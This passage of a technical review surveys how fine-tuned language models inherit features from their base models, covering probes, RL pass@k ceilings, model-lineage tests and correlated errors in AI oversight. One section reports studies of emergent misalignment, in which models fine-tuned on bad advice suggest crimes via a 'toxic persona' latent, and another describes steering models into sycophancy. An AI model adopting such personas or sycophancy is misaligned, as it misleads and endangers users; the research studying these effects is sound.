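| Topic of the article | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on fewer than 2,000 correct examples made the model good at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on chats. A probe trained on chats could still separate the chats about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model).

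The fine-tuned model seems to have applied what it learned from the news to the chats. Laubrock trained a probe in the base model on news, then ran it on the chats. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Word-counting classifiers trained on the same news predicted the answers less well, which suggests that fine-tuning connected the answer to features the base model already had.

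The experiment shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of a readout. It doesn't explain the original decline, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. Those conversations were only about 2% of the original data, and Laubrock trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model.

This suggests that, for blind spots that come from readout, a shared base matters less than similar fine-tuning data. The two main descendants of OLMo 3 already differed somewhat after supervised fine-tuning. On the newspaper segments, $d'$ fell from +0.60 in the base model to +0.08 in the Think version and −0.28 in the Instruct version. Two such models might catch some of each other's errors, unless their developers fine-tuned them on the same misleading examples.

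A probe trained on news may not fix such an error either, because it would make much the same errors on the chats as the fine-tuned model. A developer would need labelled chats to find the information the model already encodes about them.

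## Tracing misaligned personas and reasoning habits back to the base model

Training on fewer than 2,000 judgments of news articles was enough to connect OLMo 2's answers about authorship to features its base model already had. Larger changes in behaviour may happen in a similar way. A chat model fine-tuned on bad advice can start recommending crimes, and a model trained on written reasoning learns to stop and reconsider. Researchers have found that part of the internal cause of both habits was present before the fine-tuning. They disagree more about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear.

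### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly.

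To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of its pretraining data. The dictionary never saw the bad advice, so the narrow fine-tuning could not have put any latents into it. They then searched it in three steps:

1. They ran the original chat model and nine misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
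2. They took the top 1,000 and added each one's direction to the original model's activations, to see which made it misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
3. They subtracted the same directions in the misaligned models, to see which made them behave better.

This left ten latents. The strongest, which was tenth in the ranking, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona direction made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

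Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many characters, some of whom would give bad advice. Making such a character more active lowers the loss on bad training examples, but it also brings out the character's other habits. Reinforcement learning produced the same effect in the reasoning model o3-mini, although a reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer. This fits the idea that the persona was already in the model and easy to activate. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

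The toxic persona latent was noticeably more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad. The model's answers to the test prompts showed no misalignment at that level. They became misaligned only when the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

The researchers reversed the effect with very little data. They trained the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

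This is good evidence that the persona existed before the training on bad advice. It is weaker evidence that the persona came from the base model, because the comparison started with a finished chat model and the steering took place in chat models. The search also could not have found a completely new direction.

### The same method on an ordinary chat model

Dumas and colleagues tried a similar ranking on Gemma 2 2B. They used a base model's dictionary to look for latents specific to the chat model, and found nothing they could interpret. They offer several possible reasons:

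- Template tokens may have distorted the activations.
- They did not filter the latents by steering, as the OpenAI group did.
- Base and chat models may simply differ too much.
- Their dictionary may have been too small or undertrained.
- They had trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, and not on pretraining text alone.

The OpenAI group compared two chat models that differed by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples on one subject, while the Gemma comparison covered all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The steering filter also requires a known behaviour to test for. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward and expect that longer fine-tuning might need other tools, such as crosscoders.

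### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write "Wait" and try another approach, a behavior researchers call backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for its origin in Llama 3.1 8B and a version of that model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

They had the reasoning model work through 300 prompts and used GPT-4o to mark where it backtracked. They then ran both models on this text. To find a direction for each model, they took its average layer 10 activation about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the average over a wider set of positions. Measuring this early makes the direction more likely to reflect something that leads to backtracking, and not just the word "Wait".

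The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. But neither one made the base model backtrack.

The base model therefore already computes a direction that makes the reasoning model reconsider through its later layers. The direction persisted through fine-tuning, but steering along it does not make the base model reconsider, so fine-tuning must also have changed how the layers after layer 10 use it. Refusal showed almost the reverse pattern. The chat model's refusal direction worked in base models, while the base model's own direction often failed in the chat model.

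It is unclear what the direction represents. It does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", and it is active across much of the text, including places where no backtracking follows. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model and did not identify the change in the later layers.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

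In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the broader idea that a base model might already be able to carry out the steps of good reasoning and need only to be told when to use each one.

They first trained very small sparse autoencoders on the reasoning models' activations, averaged over each sentence. The dictionaries they chose had 5 to 15 latents, which correspond to kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained a steering direction in the base model for each kind of step.

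The resulting hybrid lets the base model write. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the reasoning model's dictionary picks a kind of step, and the hybrid adds the matching direction to the base model's activations. The score is the share of the accuracy gap that this closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}.$$

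These are the results for four of the nine pairs on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
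| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R1 distillation | DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

Across three sets of maths problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the four models trained only with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches their table only if the average includes QwQ, and the four distilled models alone average about 8%.

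They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Ward and colleagues studied the Llama model in the last row, and their result is consistent with this one. Even when the base model already has the direction for a behaviour, steering with it can't produce that behaviour if the model's later layers don't respond to it.

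Controls on two of the models trained with reinforcement learning suggest that the directions matter. The full method recovered about 77% of their gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random cut this to 20–28%, and random directions gave worse results than the base model. The poor results for distilled models are harder to interpret, because the researchers acknowledge that their training may have missed suitable directions.

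The hybrid also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which runs alongside it and determines when to intervene. A few well-placed token choices can raise accuracy substantially. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

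Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. Some of what reinforcement learning adds may therefore be an opening that leads the base model into a more careful style. Most of the gain still depended on later choices, and using the base model's own top choices at those positions recovered much less of it.

### A ceiling measured by pass@k

If reinforcement learning only selects among things the base model can already do, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

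$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves A in 30% of attempts and B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90% of attempts and B never:

| | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, yet the base model can solve more of the test.

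Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, code and visual reasoning after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$.

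Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every $k$ they tested, consistent with the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found.

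There is a simple reason to expect such a ceiling. A common training method samples a group of answers to each problem and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer fails, every advantage is zero. The rewards then teach the model nothing about the problems it most needs to learn.

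### Replies to the ceiling

A model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 fell, because losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why losses are so common. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

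Some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solved. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. But a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, though very rarely.

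Longer training has given mixed results, so the number of steps evidently doesn't determine the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% on two benchmarks, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By contrast, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% over a small OLMo 2 model's reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which long, carefully controlled training raised the ceiling on what models could solve.

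The clearest challenge comes from composed skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model string operations under meaningless names such as "func_16", then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen and longer chains than those in training. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

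A blog summary of the study, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that the base model caught up on single operations in pass@k tests when given more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' work. On chains of three or more operations, the trained model kept a large advantage even at high $k$. The training had to include some combinations, because practising single operations was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on separate maths skills did not reliably help models combine them.

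Composition also helps on less artificial problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model averaged 69% accuracy on chains of three linked maths problems after training on linked pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. These averages don't show whether the base model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

### Where the dispute stands

Much of the disagreement seems to come from testing different situations. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on tasks that pretraining had not covered heavily, and only when the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard maths benchmarks often consist of tasks that pretraining has covered heavily.

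Earlier fine-tuning also affects what reinforcement learning improves. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the checkpoint first went through supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly improved pass@1. A comparison that starts from an instruction-tuned model may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can add to a base model.

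Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, give a controlled example of selection. They taught versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles forwards, backwards or both ways. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the model that knew both methods learned which to use and reached at least 95% accuracy, while those that knew only one levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The models got better at the methods they had but developed no new ones. This is compatible with Yuan and colleagues' result if learning to chain known operations counts as improving an old method. The two groups partly disagree about what counts as new.

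Solutions from another model can raise the ceiling more directly. Cai and colleagues added a few solutions from a teacher model before each round of reinforcement learning and improved pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over five starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Their result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can raise the ceiling.

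Reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least by combining old ones, but on familiar maths problems it often does little more than make good solutions more likely. It can also make rare solutions disappear, which *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats as the more urgent problem. This loss may be partly avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues borrowed only the tokens on which their two models disagreed, the combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the results could differ in models that receive far more reinforcement learning.

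### What a ceiling says about features

Pass@k measures a model's answers, which are only loosely connected to its internal features. A model could solve the same problems as its base using different computations, much as Zhou's paired descendants wrote identical responses but divided the work between their layers differently. A model could also solve problems its base can't without gaining new features. Yuan and colleagues' model could already perform each operation, and may have needed only a new circuit to pass the result of one to the next.

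Bangera and Gupta inserted arithmetic mistakes into the solutions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained probes to detect them at 13 checkpoints during reinforcement learning. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for the main type of error, while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Reinforcement learning evidently did not make these mistakes much easier to detect from the activations. But the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't include the base model. Training a new probe at each checkpoint would also miss a change in the direction that represents the mistakes, or in how the model uses that direction.

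A base model's rare successes are more informative than its failures. If it occasionally writes a long, valid solution, it must be able to carry out each step given the text so far, so it is unlikely to lack the necessary features altogether. Failure in 256 attempts is much weaker evidence that the features are missing, since the base models that misjudged negated statements still had relevant information in their activations.

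A high pass@10 is weak evidence of ability on yes-or-no questions, because a model that approves or rejects prescriptions at random will give at least one correct answer in ten tries 99.9% of the time.

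## What models of one lineage share that unrelated models do not

A feature shared by a base model and its chat version is evidence of inheritance only if unrelated models, meaning models that started from different random weights, are less likely to share it. For example, a base model and its chat version both have a direction for truth, but perhaps any two models trained on the web develop one. Most of the studies described so far compared a descendant only with its own base. Comparisons of unrelated models suggest that they share many features but represent them in different coordinates.

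### Translating between unrelated models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took pairs of models of different sizes and tested whether one model's activations can be translated into the other's. They used an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds an offset:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b.$$

They fitted $P$ and $b$ on ordinary text, along with a second map in the opposite direction, then used the maps to stitch the early layers of each model to the late layers of the other. They trained the maps only to match activations, not to predict the next token, which makes it harder for the maps to achieve a low loss in some unnatural way. The table gives the loss on web text.

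| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's late layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The GPT-2 hybrid that started in the small model did about as well as the small model alone. The other hybrids lost more. For the one that started in Gemma 2B, the typical probability of the right token was less than half what it is for Gemma 2B alone. So the models have enough in common for a hybrid to work, but the translation between them is far from perfect.

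Individual directions also transferred to varying degrees. Probes trained on the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on translated activations from the larger one as probes trained on the larger model itself. In the Gemma pair, translated steering directions for changing the language of a reply worked almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for more common languages. A translated sparse autoencoder was better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because the smaller model's activations have fewer dimensions, so an autoencoder translated from it can cover only part of the larger model's activation space.

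Features for the structure of a text mostly transferred fairly well, while features for its meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds in GPT-2 by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. A feature that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural.

All these pairs come from the same family, with the same training data and tokenizer. Comparing them shows what models have in common despite different sizes and random starting weights, but not how much they would still have in common if their training data differed.

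In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two models from different companies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared crosscoder latents closest to it, and added up those latents' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the sum made it sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the Llama direction, so the crosscoder had not just learned one latent for sycophancy.

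They also found latents exclusive to one model. One in Qwen controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. As a check, they translated the directions of exclusive latents with a separately trained linear map and used them to steer the other model. Many still had very different effects there than in the original model. But both models had gone through post-training, so the differences may not come from their base models. The study also doesn't measure what proportion of features the two models share, because the researchers fixed the exclusive share of the dictionary at 5% in advance.

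### Features and coordinates

The order of the dimensions in a model's activations is arbitrary. If someone shuffles them, and shuffles the weights to match, the model computes exactly the same function. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled Llama 3.1 8B this way and made similar shuffles inside its layers. The cosine similarity between the original and shuffled weights was only 0.04. A probe trained on the original would fail on the shuffled copy, even though the two have identical features.

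In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Llama 2 7B's activations to tell truthful answers from false ones, then applied it to other models without mapping their activations into Llama's coordinates. It was about 80% accurate on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral 7B. Mistral may still have a truth feature, since a classifier that reads its activations in Llama's coordinates would fail whether or not Mistral had one.

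A direction that works in a descendant without translation is therefore evidence of ancestry. If it works in another model only after translation, that suggests the two models have similar features, but this test is easier to pass. A map between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium has nearly 800,000 adjustable numbers and can build one model's direction from a mixture of many directions in the other. Its success shows that both models represent the information linearly, but they may divide it into features differently.

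### How similar are unrelated models?

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations without needing a map. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables match:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, L \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert\, \lVert L \rVert}.$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the tables after centring, and $\langle K, L \rangle$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. CKA is high if both models represent medical questions as similar to each other and different from legal questions, even if the models use different coordinates.

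Zhang and colleagues proposed using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' representations are, to identify models descended from a given base model. On 200 examples, models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models. That would suggest unrelated models represent text very differently.

Tang and colleagues got much higher figures for unrelated models. They first showed that the usual CKA formula is badly biased when there are few inputs and many dimensions. It gave 0.976 for two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions, while a corrected formula gave 0.001. Random vectors are nearly unrelated to each other, so each set's table of similarities contains little except the similarity of every vector to itself, which makes the two tables almost identical.

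Even with the correction, seven base models with no common ancestor had similarities of 0.61 to 0.80, averaging 0.69. The same architectures with random weights averaged 0.46, so training had made the models more alike. In a separate comparison at one layer, base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model averaged 0.80 and unrelated models averaged 0.65, though the two ranges overlapped. For example, Qwen3 1.7B base was slightly closer to Qwen2.5 7B base (0.685) than to its own Instruct version (0.674).

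It is unclear why the two studies' figures for unrelated models differ so much. The bias can't explain the difference, because correcting for it would only lower the 0.24. The studies tested mostly different models and may have prepared the activations differently. If the newer figures are more accurate, much of the similarity between a base model and its chat version would exist even without common ancestry. But CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a similarity of 0.65 does not mean two models share 65% of their features.

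### Identifying a descendant from its weights

Weights distinguish related models from unrelated ones much more clearly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the arbitrary order of the hidden units in each MLP. There is reason to expect unit 57 of a base model to resemble unit 57 of its descendant more than the descendant's other units, but no reason to expect this of two models with separate random starting weights.

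The test works in three steps:

1. At each layer, compare the weights of every unit in one model with those of every unit in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.
2. Measure how strongly the pairing agrees with the original order. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, so this gives an exact p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement by chance.
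3. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

Among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on about 750 billion further tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The test found Llama 1 and Llama 2, which have the same developer but separate starting weights, to be independent.

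To check whether similar data could cause a false positive, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. After 18 billion tokens, the test's p-value was 0.82. The test therefore detects shared starting weights rather than shared training data. It doesn't measure whether the two OLMo models learned the same features.

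Someone could fool this test by shuffling a model's units. A more robust version pairs the units twice, each time using a different kind of activation, and checks whether the two pairings agree. A shuffle would have to change both kinds of activation in the same way. This version still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after researchers retrained any one of the descendant's MLPs from scratch. It also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

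Models' outputs were a poor guide to their ancestry. Code Llama is descended from Llama 2, but its next-token predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

### Ancestry in the way layers change activations

Tang and colleagues also looked for signs of ancestry in how activations change from layer to layer. For each input, they measured how large a change each layer makes relative to the activation it receives,

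$$\rho_\ell = \frac{\lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert},$$

as well as how this differs from the previous layer and how far the activation has moved from its starting point. They subtracted the average over all inputs, so the comparison depends on which inputs each layer changes unusually much or little. They call the method TrFP.

They tested seven families of eight models, including instruction-tuned, merged and distilled versions, and called two models related if their similarity was at least 0.5:

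| What the method compares | Average, related pairs | Average, unrelated pairs | Related pairs identified | Unrelated pairs identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by cosine similarity | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| Activations at one layer, by CKA (REEF) | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| Changes from layer to layer (TrFP) | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

REEF's score of 0% is partly due to the threshold, since unrelated pairs still score lower on average than related ones. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used REEF to rank possible sources rather than apply a threshold. REEF ranked the right source first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21.

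The success of TrFP suggests that unrelated models can reach similar activations through different layer-by-layer changes, and that a descendant keeps much of its base model's pattern of changes. But TrFP measures only how much each layer changes the activation, not which features or circuits are responsible. Fine-tuning could connect an existing feature to a new answer, as it seems to have done for backtracking, without much effect on TrFP's averages.

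### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Tang and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with six of its descendants:

| Descendant | Further training tokens | Cosine similarity of weights | CKA of activations | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
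| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the weights. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens changed them a lot, but the activations still matched the base model's almost perfectly by these measures. This doesn't always hold, since the base model's dictionary failed on the chat version of Gemma v1 2B.

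Zhang and colleagues had reported a weight similarity of only 0.025 for WizardMath and about 0.01 for the three models below it. The WizardMath figure is hard to believe, given how little extra training the model had. The comparison likely paired weights that did not correspond between the two models. Tang and colleagues matched corresponding weights before comparing them.

Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When the researchers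 repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the models did at least as well on their tests as the originals.

Later work corrected both the numbers and the explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. But models usually store weights in BF16, a format in which the gap between neighbouring values depends on the size of the weight. A weight of 0.0005 can move by two of these gaps and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that accounts for this and found that, in a newer set of models, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a 1.5-billion-weight model with unusually long training.

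Much of the remaining difference comes from rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a training signal at each step, but about 99% of the resulting changes disappear when the training program rounds the weights to BF16. A change has to be larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight to survive. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or 26 times the typical step in their reinforcement learning runs. The program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so many small steps in the same direction can eventually add up to a change that appears in BF16.

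Reinforcement learning may leave most of a released model's weights identical to the base model's, but Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread over nearly every layer and weight matrix. The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's features or circuits changed. Preference training altered GPT-2's toxic behaviour through tiny changes to many neurons, while supervised fine-tuning can alter nearly every weight and leave the overall cosine similarity above 0.99.

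The base model also seems to influence which weights change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They attribute the overlap to the structure of the pretrained weights. Rounding alone could produce some of it, because small weights are the most likely to show a change after rounding in any run.

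Training can change the same weights in two models but move them in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that, at each layer, two models trained with reinforcement learning changed in nearly unrelated directions, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning changed in more similar ones.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a different kind of evidence that models of one lineage share an internal code. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, a teacher model with some trait, such as a strong preference for cats, generated sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data never mentioned cats. This happened mainly when teacher and student shared a base model. A plausible explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and that training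 on them moves a student with similar weights towards the same trait.

The effect is weaker evidence about more distantly related models. In the setup described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher can get its trait from a prompt alone, in which case teacher and student start with exactly the same weights. Two descendants with very different fine-tuning would be a harder test. The paper also attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may occur less readily when developers train all of a model's weights rather than a small added set.

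### What to credit to ancestry

Du and colleagues found that base and post-trained models share most of their clearest entropy neurons. The sign of common ancestry is that the entropy features are in the same neurons, with nearly the same weights. The presence of such features is not enough, because Chen and colleagues found that they also keep their role when translated from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. By the same reasoning, the signs of common ancestry in other earlier results are that the truth direction worked in Llama Instruct without translation and that the same attention heads tracked boxes in LLaMA and its descendants.

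Some similarities need both a common base and similar training. The refusal direction from one descendant of Llama 3.1 8B largely worked in another, while the base model's direction mostly did not. The direction could be used unchanged because the two descendants share a base, but it probably comes more from their similar training on what to refuse.

A cleaner test would be to train two base models on the same data from different starting weights, fine-tune both in the same several ways, and compare the fine-tuned models within and across the two families. The two OLMo models come closest, but they were trained on only 18 billion tokens, and the researchers used them only to check the independence tests.

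Choosing two prescription-checking models with different bases therefore does not guarantee that their features differ. If the difference between milligrams and micrograms rarely matters in pretraining data, both bases may fail to represent it. A different base is more likely to help with the features for meaning that did not translate well between models.

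## Whether descendants of one base make the same mistakes

Comparing models' mistakes directly tests whether they share blind spots. Many studies have compared models in general, and even unrelated models make the same mistakes much more often than expected by chance. Few studies have compared models fine-tuned differently from the same base, and the results are mixed.

### Measuring shared mistakes without measuring accuracy

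How often two models give the same answer depends mostly on how accurate they are. Suppose two models answer questions with four options and their errors are independent. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they match on a third of that 4%, so they agree on about 65% of the questions in total. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90%, even though their errors would still be independent.

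Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this by looking only at questions that both models get wrong:

$$\text{agreement on errors} = \frac{\text{questions where both give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions where both are wrong}}.$$

On 1,000 questions, the two models with 80% accuracy would by chance both err on about 40 and give the same wrong answer on about 13 of those, a rate of one third. The expected rate for the more accurate pair is also one third. If the first pair gave the same wrong answer on 24 of the 40 instead, the rate would be 60%, and the two models would clearly have something in common.

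This measure is useless for yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong have always given the same answer. It also ignores how often two models err together, which is what matters when one prescription checker backs up another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that covers this case, called error consistency:

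$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

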